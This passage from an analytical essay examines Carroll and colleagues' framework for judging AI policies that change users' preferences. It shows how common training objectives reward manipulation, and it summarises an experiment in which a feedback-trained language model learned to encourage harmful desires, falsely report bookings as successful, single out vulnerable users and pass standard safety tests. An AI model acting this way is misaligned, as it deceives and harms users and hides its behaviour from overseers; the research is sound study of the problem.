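under each of them, so the policy passes. Yet in half of all cases every version of Taylor is worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. If the assistant treats a thousand people like this, about five hundred of them lose. A policy with a 99% chance of a gain of 11 and a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 passes as well, with an average gain of 0.89.

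Carroll and colleagues write that their criterion guarantees "no harm to any 'self' by construction". This is true of expected totals, but a reader could easily mistake it for a promise about actual outcomes. The coin toss between Taylor's careers is a milder case. If Taylor the teacher scores cooking at −1, then under that reward function the result is worse than inaction whenever the coin lands on cooking, even though the average gain is positive.

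Maximizing expected utility is defensible when the numbers come from Taylor's choices between gambles, because they then reflect how much Taylor minds taking risks. An average gain of 10 would mean that Taylor would choose the restaurant knowing the odds, so the assistant would do nothing wrong by recommending it. But Carroll and colleagues picture a person assigning a value to each possible transition, and such ratings may not reflect how willing that person is to risk one outcome for another. Developers who doubt the ratings could add a limit on the probability of a loss. A limit of 5% would rule out the restaurant but allow the 1% chance of losing 1,000, so they would probably want to limit the size of the loss too.

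### A later self who wants to stop

The test is also a judgment made at the start, for the whole period. Imagine an assistant that coaches an ambitious amateur runner through a two-year training programme. After a year she is tired of running. These are the gains over never having started, by year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{ambitious}}$ | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| $R_{\text{tired}}$ | +25 | −15 | +10 |

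Both totals are positive, so the full programme is UD. At the end of the first year, however, the runner is in the tired state and wants the coaching to stop, because under her present reward function the rest of the programme would lose her 15 points. The full programme still counts as acceptable because the 25 points she credits to the first year outweigh that loss, even though she keeps those points whether or not she continues.

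The test also allows the coach to stop after one year, which has gains of 10 and 25. Neither plan is better under both reward functions, so a search for an efficient policy could return either. Developers could repeat the test after the first year to compare continuing with stopping. The second year would then fail, with a gain of −15 under the tired reward function. But this makes inaction from the current step the baseline, which gives the agent credit for repairing damage it caused.

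Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person can't switch it off. If the runner can switch the coach off, the model should include the chance that she will. Otherwise the developers have tested a two-year programme, but the runner receives only the first year. Stopping early does no harm in this example, but it would if the first year had only drawbacks and the benefits came in the second.

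### Earlier tests of the same kind

Carroll and colleagues present their test as a generalisation of one for nudges, which are attempts by institutions to steer people's decisions. As they describe it, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could change her preferences so that she approves of it, and he proposed that she should approve both before and after. He requires this only of her "global" utilities, which already give some weight to her values at other times. Showing Bob conspiracy theories passes Paul and Sunstein's test because influenced Bob is pleased with the result, but it fails the before-and-after test because natural Bob is not.

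UD extends the before-and-after test to policies with many steps, and it includes versions of the person that the nudge never produces. If the system encourages Taylor to cook, the before-and-after test uses the reward functions of the undecided Taylor and of Taylor the cook. UD also uses the reward function of the teacher Taylor might have become. If the teacher scores cooking at −1, the two tests give different results.

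The precedent in economics concerns people whose choices depend on when they make them. Economists sometimes treat such a person as a series of selves, one for each date, and apply the Pareto criterion across the selves. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say that option $y$ weakly dominates option $x$ if $u_d(y) \geq u_d(x)$ for every self $d$, with a strict inequality for at least one. If we replace selves with cognitive states and options with policies, a UD policy is one that either weakly dominates inaction or ties with it under every reward function. The multi-self criterion is normally used to find options that nothing dominates, and by that standard any policy for Bob is acceptable. UD compares a policy only with inaction and requires it to do at least as well under every reward function.

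Unlike cognitive states, time-dated selves in the economic literature generally care only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under this assumption, saving everything for the last period of life is always a multi-self Pareto optimum, even for someone whose preferences are consistent over time. Any earlier spending leaves less for the last self, who doesn't care about the past. Bernheim and Rangel consider the assumption unwarranted because people can't choose their own past consumption, so no choice can confirm it.

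In a DR-MDP each reward function also scores the earlier steps, so this particular result doesn't arise, but the objection about evidence still applies. No choice that influenced Bob makes can reveal what he thinks about the day before he changed, so his score for that day has to come from what he says or from an extrapolation. Bernheim and Rangel also work out what follows from admitting complete ignorance about what later selves think of the past, and requiring a plan to be a multi-self optimum whatever those views are. For a consumer dividing a fixed lifetime budget, only the plans the first self likes best qualify. Later selves' preferences don't affect which plans qualify, because their views on the past are unknown. The claim that influenced Bob's scores should count from the first day therefore depends on trusting what people report about times they can no longer affect.

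Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal starts from choices instead of utilities. They separate the options a person faces from what they call the ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant when evaluating the result. Examples are when she chooses and which option is the default. Hunger isn't one, because it changes what a meal is worth to her. One option is strictly unambiguously chosen over another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, under any ancillary condition that counts. In the weak version, she chooses the second only when she is also willing to choose the first.

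UD is an instance of the weak version if we assume that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ chooses the policies with the highest $EU_\theta$, and that we can ask what she would choose from any set of policies in any cognitive state. If $\pi$ is UD, then whenever inaction is among her best options, $\pi$ has at least as high an $EU_\theta$, so she is willing to choose $\pi$ too. If $\pi$ isn't UD, it has a lower $EU_\theta$ than inaction for some $\theta$, and in that state she would choose inaction if these were the only two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove a corresponding result, that the multi-self criterion coincides with unambiguous choice under the same kind of assumptions.

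They also explain why the second assumption fails for people who make choices over time. A consumer can't choose Monday's spending on Tuesday, so some combinations of options and ancillary conditions never occur. Similarly, Bob can't first become a conspiracy theorist and then choose whether the system should have influenced him on the first day. The correspondence between UD and unambiguous choice relies on such hypothetical choices.

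A person's actual choices may also fail to give a transitive ranking. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, and who picks $a$ when all three are available but $c$ when only $a$ and $c$ are. Here $a$ is unambiguously chosen over $b$, and $b$ over $c$, but $a$ isn't unambiguously chosen over $c$. They prove that the strict relation has no cycles, so one can still use it to identify improvements. UD avoids this complication because if one policy beats a second under every reward function, and the second also does so against a third, then the first beats the third under every reward function.

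The larger difference appears when the person's judgments conflict. Bernheim and Rangel want a standard that never overrules a choice, so anything she would choose in a condition that counts can't be improved on. If both of Bob's cognitive states count, their standard can't rank leaving him alone against influencing him. UD favours leaving him alone, but that preference comes from making inaction the baseline, not from Bob's choices or scores.

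Bernheim and Rangel face a similar decision when they work out how much money would compensate someone for a change. Suppose a person is about to lose an item that she values at anything from 20 to 50 dollars, depending on an arbitrary number she has just heard. She would always accept the loss for more than 50 dollars and always refuse it for less than 20, but between those amounts her answer depends on the number. They report both figures and treat the gap as unavoidable when evaluating welfare from conflicting choices. UD corresponds to the higher figure. A test modelled on the lower figure would allow a policy unless every reward function rated it below inaction, and every policy for Bob would pass.

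## How common objectives choose policies worse than inaction

Developers don't usually apply a test like UD when they train a system. They choose an objective and train the system to reach the highest total, without comparing the result with an idle system. Carroll and colleagues examine seven objectives of this kind. All seven fit one form,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{(\cdot)}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

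and they differ mainly in which reward function takes the empty place at step $t$:

| Objective | What scores step $t$ | Similar practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $R_{\theta_t}$ | Recommenders trained to collect clicks over a long period |
| Final | $R_{\theta_H}$ | Ratings that people give after seeing a whole output |
| Initial | $R_{\theta_0}$ | Learning a user's reward function once, then optimising it over long simulated conversations |
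| Natural shifts | $\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | Research proposals from 2022, including one for recommenders |
| Constrained real-time | $R_{\theta_t}$, allowing only policies with $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | None (Carroll and colleagues' own suggestion) |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}$, choosing each action for its own step alone | Most recommenders in use |
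| Privileged | $R_{\theta^*}$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Attempts to infer what people would want without their biases |

These objectives match training practice only loosely. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's observations reveal the person's cognitive state, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way, and that training covers every situation that matters. The match also depends on what counts as a step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind raters prefer. RLHF resembles final reward if each fragment of text is a step, because the rater judges all the steps after reading the last one. It resembles myopic reward if each reply is a single step.

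### Scores that change with the person

Real-time reward judges each moment by the reward function the person has at that moment, and it can favor harmful influence over inaction. Its appeal is that the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. A recommender trained on clicks uses this objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at the time. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so influencing him at all $H$ steps scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while doing nothing scores $10H$. Inaction wins 20 to 0 over two steps, but influence wins 100 to 30 over three, even though it is 330 points worse than inaction under Bob's natural reward function.

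At least influenced Bob is pleased with that result. Carroll and colleagues give another case in which nobody is. A person's original reward function gives 5 points to a step on which the system does nothing and 0 to a step on which it influences her. Her influenced reward function gives 25 and 20. As with Bob, influence changes her state for the next step, and doing nothing returns her to the original one. She prefers inaction by 5 points in either state, so the case isn't even normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, however, the plan with the highest real-time total is to influence her twice and then do nothing:

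| Scored by | Influence, influence, nothing | Nothing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Her reward function at each step | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| $R_{\text{original}}$ | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| $R_{\text{influenced}}$ | 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 |

The plan scores 10 points below inaction under both fixed reward functions, because it loses 5 points in each of the two influenced steps. Its real-time total is still 30 points higher than inaction's, because her influenced reward function gives every action 20 points more than her original one does. Over two steps this adds 40 points, which outweighs the 10-point loss. If we subtract 20 from both influenced scores, her ranking of policies stays the same, but doing nothing now maximizes real-time reward.

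A defender of real-time reward could reply that the extra 20 points are real, perhaps because the influenced person enjoys life more, and that the system ought to bring that about. Carroll and colleagues consider this reply but side with the person, because her reward functions agree with each other and should already reflect what the change is worth to her. Their argument is convincing if she understood what influenced life would be like before she gave her original scores. It is less convincing if she had been unwell for so long that she couldn't imagine feeling better.

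Carroll and colleagues argue that changing Bob's numbers would not save real-time reward. A defender could say the numbers are wrong because, if natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty of −100 should grow with the number of steps affected until the change no longer increases total reward. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could lower his again, and the process would never settle.

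Bob's case also suggests that a one-off cost won't deter a system that plans far enough ahead, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. It covers finite problems with two cognitive states, in which every action has a certain result. The person starts out uninfluenced, only a particular action in a reachable state can influence her, and she never changes back. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The theorem requires some policy, starting just after the influence, to satisfy

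$$\bar r_{\text{after influence}} - \max_{\pi \text{ never influences}} \bar r(\pi) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

In the proof, the influencing policy takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence, so it can lose only a fixed number of points by then. After that, it pulls ahead by more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, so over a long enough horizon its lead exceeds the loss. For example, if changing someone's mind loses 200 points and then yields 2 extra points per step, the system recovers the loss after 100 more steps, so a system that plans over 500 steps will do it.

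The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he changes back when the system stops, though similar arithmetic applies to him. It also requires one average to be strictly greater than the other. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which both averages equal 1, and influence is optimal when the number of steps is odd but not when it is even. The theorem doesn't show that the influence is harmful, since a tutoring system that makes a pupil fond of mathematics can meet the same condition.

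Under final reward, the person judges everything at the end, on the argument that people refine their views over time and so should judge best in hindsight. But the system has had the whole period to influence those views. After one video, Bob gives that video 100 points, whereas natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone, so influencing him scores higher with a horizon of just one step. Under his natural reward function, the gain from influencing him is −110.

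When neither reward function favours influence, the plan that maximises final reward is to do nothing twice and influence her on the last step. All three steps are then scored by her influenced reward function, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, compared with 15 if the system never acts. Under either fixed reward function, this plan is 5 points worse than inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and concealment by language models may have a similar origin, since RLHF rewards whatever makes the rater approve of the reply, including leaving out facts.

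### Scores fixed in advance

A system that can change a person's reward function can score higher merely by making her easier to please. To prevent this, developers might score everything with the reward function she had at the start. Carroll and colleagues apply this initial-reward objective to a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The developers learn his reward function at that point and train the chatbot to maximise it over long simulated conversations. They should expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have come to question them.

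Carroll and colleagues call this kind of result reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy keeps him one. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system changes him again, which loses 110 points per step under his natural reward function. Relearning his reward function every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

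A robot can lock in a person's preferences without persuading her, by blocking her actions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person sharing a kitchen in a cooking game, where the person comes to enjoy whichever task she does. She starts out caring about the score and about delivering finished soups. If she puts an onion in a pot because it is on her way, she will begin to like onions and will deliver fewer soups, so a robot that maximises her initial reward function stops her from doing it. A robot that maximises real-time or final reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a person who likes onions collects more reward, and the robot can block the plates until she starts working with onions.

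A system that maximizes a person's initial reward function may have to change her to satisfy it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he is averse to it. In their version, unhappy Derek scores being a poet at −10 per step. To complete the example, suppose that each step is a year, that ambitious Derek scores being a poet at 10, and that both score any other life at 0. A year of encouragement makes him an unhappy poet the next year, and a year without it makes him give up poetry and recover his ambition.

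Under the initial-reward objective over four years, the assistant encourages Derek from the start, so he spends three years as a poet. Ambitious Derek values the plan at 30 and unhappy Derek values it at −30, so it fails UD. He is unhappy in all three years, so the real-time total is also −30. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, since the objective doesn't count unhappy Derek's evaluation. The objective doesn't reward the assistant for changing Derek in itself, but the life he wanted makes him unhappy.

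Final reward produces an odder plan, in which the assistant encourages Derek for three years and stops in the fourth. Carroll and colleagues report the same pattern for this case. By the end Derek is ambitious again and gives 30 points to three years that he disliked while living them. If the assistant had kept encouraging him, he would have been unhappy at the end and scored the years at −30 in total.

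The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the reward function the person would have had by then without the system. If Alice would have stopped worrying about her health by spring, the carefree Alice's reward function scores the steps after that, whatever the assistant does to her in the meantime. This doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would stay ambitious, so his ambitious reward function gets all the weight at every step and the assistant still turns him into a poet. The objective ignores any cognitive state that arises only because of the system, even though the person may be in that state when they live with the results. It also gives no credit for helping someone become a better judge than they would otherwise have been.

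Developers who are confident that one reward function is right can privilege it. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a demanding version, coherent extrapolated volition, which refers to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. More modest methods try to correct people's feedback for known biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective when the choice of $\theta^*$ leads to good behaviour. For instance, privileging natural Bob makes the system leave him alone. Privileging the energised Diana makes the personal trainer nudge her at every step, and over ten steps the gain under her tired reward function is −1,100. The trainer fails UD, yet many people would approve of the nudging. Failing UD shows that some reachable version of the person objects, but one can still think that this version is wrong.

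Some developers may privilege a reward function without meaning to. If a system can't tell which cognitive state a piece of feedback came from, training blends the scores of different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues note that this blend acts as a privileged reward function, possibly one that nobody could ever hold. They add that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines users' preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. Such a rule seems unlikely to give the right weights to a person's past and future selves.

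### Planning less far ahead, or forbidding influence

Long horizons reward a system for influencing users, so one option is to optimize only the next step's reward. This objective is called myopic reward, and most recommenders in use appear to optimize it. Influence can still increase reward within a single step, as Carroll and colleagues show with their clickbait example. The following numbers are made up to fit their description. Showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing, and in this version a single clickbait item leaves the user permanently disillusioned.

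| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{trusting}}$ | 5 | 8 |
| $R_{\text{disillusioned}}$ | 2 | 0 |

A myopic system shows the trusting user clickbait on her first visit because it gives her a reward of 8, compared with 5 for news. She then becomes disillusioned, and the system shows her news on the remaining nine visits. She experiences a total reward of 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, compared with 50 if the system had always shown her news. The policy also fails UD because its gain is 3 under the trusting reward function but −2 under the disillusioned one. The initial reward and natural shifts objectives do worse. Both apply the trusting reward function to every visit, so they recommend clickbait all ten times, which has a gain of −20 under the disillusioned reward function.

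A system that maximises real-time reward over all ten visits takes the loss of trust into account. It shows news nine times and saves the clickbait for the last visit, when there are no later visits to spoil, for a total of 53. This policy also fails UD, with the same gains of 3 and −2, because it too replaces one news item with clickbait. UD therefore gives the same result whether the clickbait spoils nine later visits or none. The damage to the user's trust doesn't appear in either gain because each fixed reward function gives news the same score whether or not she still trusts the site. To count this damage, developers would have to include trust in the state so that the reward functions can score it.

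Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But a recommender that plans over months could addict users through strategies that a short-sighted one would not find. There may be no single horizon length that separates the cases where influence earns more than inaction from those where it earns less. In one case they construct, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction earns 1 per step. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

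Developers may also think their system is myopic when it isn't. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user's whole session will last if it shows each video, then shows the one with the longest predicted session. It seems to make one choice at a time. But if the developers keep retraining the predictor on sessions the recommender produced, each round estimates the long-term results of the current policy and then improves on it, as reinforcement learning does. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the policy that is best over the whole session. They caution that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users change, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their results.

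The constrained real-time objective excludes every policy that influences people and selects the one with the highest real-time reward from the rest. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is inaction, which passes UD. But a system can do harm without changing anyone, as the following made-up case shows.

A bank's assistant deals with a client once a month. It can do nothing, buy shares in an expensive fund for her, or explain the fund's fees. Buying the shares doesn't change her cognitive state, while explaining the fees makes her informed from the next month on.

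| | Nothing | Buy | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{uninformed}}$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $R_{\text{informed}}$ | 0 | −20 | 2 |

If the assistant does nothing, the client stays uninformed, so the constraint rules out explaining the fees except in the last month, when it would no longer affect the sequence of cognitive states. The assistant therefore buys the fund every month and collects 50 points over ten months. This policy's gain under the informed reward function is −200, so it fails UD, even though the client never becomes informed. Her informed state is reachable only because the assistant could have explained the fees. Explaining them every month would have passed, with gains of 0 and 20 under the two reward functions.

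The client is content because she lacks a fact, and the ban on influence prevents the assistant from telling her. Someone who thinks that only actual cognitive states matter will say that nobody lost anything, since she was content throughout. That would be more plausible if the two states differed in taste rather than in knowledge. If the modeller put her beliefs in the state $s$ instead, an explanation wouldn't count as influence, so the quality of the objective depends on how well the modeller separates beliefs from preferences.

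### Evidence from training

Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that such failures can occur, but the examples don't establish how often real training produces them. For recommenders, they cite mostly indirect evidence. In a 2022 simulation, Micah Carroll and others estimated users' preferences, and how these change, from the users' histories, which showed one way to learn the dynamics that a DR-MDP requires. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still unknown whether commercial recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. They regarded clickbait and language models' tendency to flatter users as consistent with the theory, but either could have other causes.

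Experiments show that people's feedback can be influenced. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour without changing what they wanted the agent to achieve. They showed some participants figures calculated from the reward function, trained others to judge by a particular rule, and changed only the wording of the question for the rest. Each intervention significantly shifted answers towards at least one of the rules tested. The effect of training didn't always last, and in a follow-up on a new task, people trained on one of the rules no longer conformed to it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed people's preferences by priming their beliefs about how capable the agent was.

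These experiments show that a person's ratings can change while their aims stay the same. Under Carroll and colleagues' informal definition of a reward function, even this kind of shift can count as a change in the reward function. An AI system trained on ratings could benefit from such a shift, but the experiments don't show that it would learn to cause one, because researchers did the influencing.

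Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to influence its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users, played by language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of use:

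| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
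| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. This happened even though the model explored only by random variation in its replies and its earlier safety training often discouraged it.

The advice setting comes closest to the problem of changing reward functions. The user begins undecided, the model's reply affects what she does, and her action affects how she rates the rest of the conversation. The model learned to make the harmful choice much more likely. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation lasted only one turn and the user already wanted what the model learned to give, so those results show that the model will indulge a preference but not that it will create one. In the booking setting, the model earned its ratings by leaving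 the user with a false belief, which counts as a change in cognitive state if the modeller includes beliefs in that state.

Williams and colleagues also made the therapy setting more realistic by making only some users vulnerable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when as few as 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful desires, while it behaved appropriately with the others. At that rate, a developer would have to read 50 randomly chosen conversations, on average, to find one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model.

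The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. In the advice setting, they arranged for the harmful choice to lead to a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can find manipulative behavior when users reward it, but not how often real users would. The model is also old and small by the standards of 2026. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the cause is exploitable feedback rather than the particular method they used.

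Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the model being trained then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

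## Searching for a Pareto efficient policy that passes the test

Each of the seven objectives can select a policy that fails UD. UD isn't enough on its own either, because a system that does nothing always passes. Carroll and colleagues therefore combine UD with Pareto efficiency in an objective they call ParetoUD. They compare only policies that pass the test, which form the set $\Pi_{\text{UD}}$. A policy $\pi$ in this set is efficient if no other policy $\pi'$ in the set dominates it, meaning that $\pi'$ does at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one. ParetoUD therefore rules out leaving Taylor stuck.

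The definition compares $\pi$ only with other policies that pass. It might seem that a failing policy could still dominate it, but this is impossible. If $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$, then for every $\theta$

$$EU_\theta(\pi') \geq EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

so $\pi'$ passes as well. A policy that is efficient within $\Pi_{\text{UD}}$ is therefore efficient among all policies, and developers who insist on UD never have to give up an improvement that every version of the person would accept. A failing policy may do better than $\pi$ under some reward functions, but under at least one it does worse than inaction and so worse than $\pi$.

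Carroll and colleagues state that $\Pi_{\text{UD}}$ always contains an efficient policy, but they don't prove it. To prove it for a finite problem, we can start from any passing policy and, among all the policies that do at least as well under every reward function, choose one with the largest sum of expected utilities. No policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have a larger sum. Developers can start from inaction or from an existing system that passes. If they start from an existing system, they get an efficient replacement whose expected utility is no lower under any reward function. This argument works only if a largest sum exists. If the agent had infinitely many actions, with gains of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on under every reward function, each action would be worse than the next and none would be efficient.

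When the set of cognitive states is discrete, Carroll and colleagues also write ParetoUD as a maximisation:

$$\max_\pi\ PE(\pi) + \sum_\theta \mathbb{I}\big(EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big).$$

$PE(\pi)$ is 1 if $\pi$ is efficient and 0 otherwise, and each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum is $|\Theta| + 1$, and only ParetoUD policies reach it. Given the proof above, we can define $PE$ as efficiency among all policies without changing the answer.

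This formula is a correct definition but a poor training signal. A policy that falls short of inaction by 0.001 under one reward function gets the same score as one that falls short by 1,000. A score of $|\Theta|$, just below the maximum, is also ambiguous, because an inefficient inaction policy and an efficient policy that fails under one reward function both get it. Computing $PE(\pi)$ for even one policy also requires comparing it with all the others.

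Carroll and colleagues say they mostly ignored the question of efficient algorithms. They expect standard reinforcement learning to handle most of their objectives and say final reward and ParetoUD may be the hardest. They add that ParetoUD may be too conservative for people to want in practice. But if developers have a small model and know all of it, they need only solve a linear programme to find a ParetoUD policy, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

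### A linear programme for small models

The method below is derived from standard multi-objective linear programming; Carroll and colleagues do not propose it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the same approach for problems in which each objective is a long-run average cost. A finite-horizon DR-MDP needs a separate set of variables for each step.

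The idea is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Let $x_t(s,\theta,a)$ be the probability that, at step $t$, the world is in state $s$, the person is in cognitive state $\theta$ and the agent takes action $a$. Together these probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. They can't be negative, and they have to agree with the starting probabilities $\mu(s,\theta)$ and with the transition function:

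$$\sum_a x_0(s,\theta,a) = \mu(s,\theta),$$
$$\sum_a x_{t+1}(s',\theta',a) = \sum_{s,\theta,a} T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\, x_t(s,\theta,a).$$

The second equation says that the probability of being in a situation equals the probability of arriving there. Any numbers that satisfy these conditions belong to some policy, which one recovers by dividing:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{x_t(s,\theta,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_t(s,\theta,a')}.$$

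If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches that situation and any action will do.

In the next formula $\theta$ is the cognitive state the person is in, so let $\phi$ stand for the cognitive state whose reward function does the scoring. Write $r_\phi(s,\theta,a)$ for the average score that $R_\phi$ gives to action $a$ in that situation, taken over the possible next states. Then

$$EU_\phi(\pi) = \sum_{t,s,\theta,a} x_t(s,\theta,a)\, r_\phi(s,\theta,a).$$

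This is linear in $x$, although it isn't linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the probabilities at successive steps multiply. The UD test therefore adds one linear constraint for each reachable reward function, and the whole problem is

$$\max_x \sum_\phi w_\phi\, EU_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad EU_\phi(\pi) \geq EU_\phi(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \ \text{for all } \phi,$$

together with the conditions on $x$. Developers can calculate the right-hand sides beforehand by running the model with an idle system. To list the reachable reward functions, they follow every transition that any action makes possible, from the start to the horizon.

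The developers choose the weights $w_\phi$, which must all be positive. Any such choice gives a ParetoUD policy. The constraints ensure that the solution passes the test. If another policy dominated it, that policy would also pass and have a larger weighted sum, so the solution would not be the maximum. This argument fails if a weight is zero. With a weight of zero on $\theta_2$, for example, gains of (6, 1) and (6, 0) would have the same weighted sum. The method also doesn't rule out any ParetoUD policy, since each one maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights. Luo and Pappas prove this for the corners of the Pareto front, which is the set of totals that efficient policies achieve, and the general theory of linear programming extends it to the rest.

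The recovered policy depends only on $s$, $\theta$ and the step, even if the developers were thinking of a policy that also uses earlier history. For the patient who does well on either of two drugs but badly if she switches between them, the reward on the second day depends on which drug she took on the first, so the state must include that drug. The recovered policy can therefore choose a drug at random on the first day and repeat it on the second.

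The programme is manageable for small problems. With 100 states of the world, 10 cognitive states, 5 actions and 20 steps, it has 100,000 variables, 20,000 equations and 10 UD constraints. Modern solvers routinely handle programmes of this size, whereas there are $5^{20{,}000}$ deterministic policies. But an assistant's state would include the text of the conversation so far, and there are too many possible conversations to list.

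### An example with four options

Suppose an agent makes one decision, two reward functions are reachable, and the options have these gains:

| Policy | Gain under $\theta_1$ | Gain under $\theta_2$ | Weighted sum (3, 1) | Passes UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 6 | 1 | 19 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 9 | −3 | 24 | No |
| A with probability 3/4, C with 1/4 | 6.75 | 0 | 20.25 | Yes |

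The weights are 3 for $\theta_1$ and 1 for $\theta_2$. Without the UD constraints, the best option is C, which leaves the person 3 points worse off than inaction under $\theta_2$. With the constraints, the solver mixes three parts of A with one part of C, so that A's gain of 3 under $\theta_2$ cancels the loss from C. This mixture has a weighted sum of 20.25. Adding B would also allow more C, but it would lose too much under $\theta_1$.

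The solver also returns a dual value for each constraint. For $\theta_2$ it is 1.25, so requiring another 0.1 points under $\theta_2$ would reduce the weighted sum by 0.125. This value can also be read as an addition to the weight of $\theta_2$. With weights of 3 and 2.25, A and C tie at 20.25.

Developers can't rely on well-chosen weights to replace the constraints, because no choice of weights singles out the mixture that the constrained programme finds. With weights of 3 and 2.25, A, C and every mixture of the two are equally good, so a solver without constraints may well return C. With a slightly lower weight on $\theta_2$ it returns C, and with a slightly higher one it returns A.

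The solution randomises between two actions because one UD constraint holds with equality. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the policy randomises in no more situations than there are UD constraints holding with equality. With 20,000 situations and 10 reward functions, the policy therefore needs to randomise in at most 10 situations.

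### If the agent may not randomise

The mixture gives a quarter of people C, and each of them loses 3 points under $\theta_2$. A developer may find that unacceptable even though the average is zero. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation.

If the agent can't randomise, A is the best option that passes, and the weighted sum falls from 20.25 to 19. The loss can be much greater. Suppose the only options besides inaction are C, with gains of 9 and −3, and another with gains of −3 and 9. Each fails the test on its own, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected gain of 3 under both reward functions. Without randomising, the agent would have to choose inaction.

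The ban matters less over several steps, because the agent can alternate between options. If it faces the choice between A, B, C and nothing four times, and the choices don't affect one another, it can take A three times and C once. The total gains are then 27 and 0, four times those of the mixture, and they don't depend on chance.

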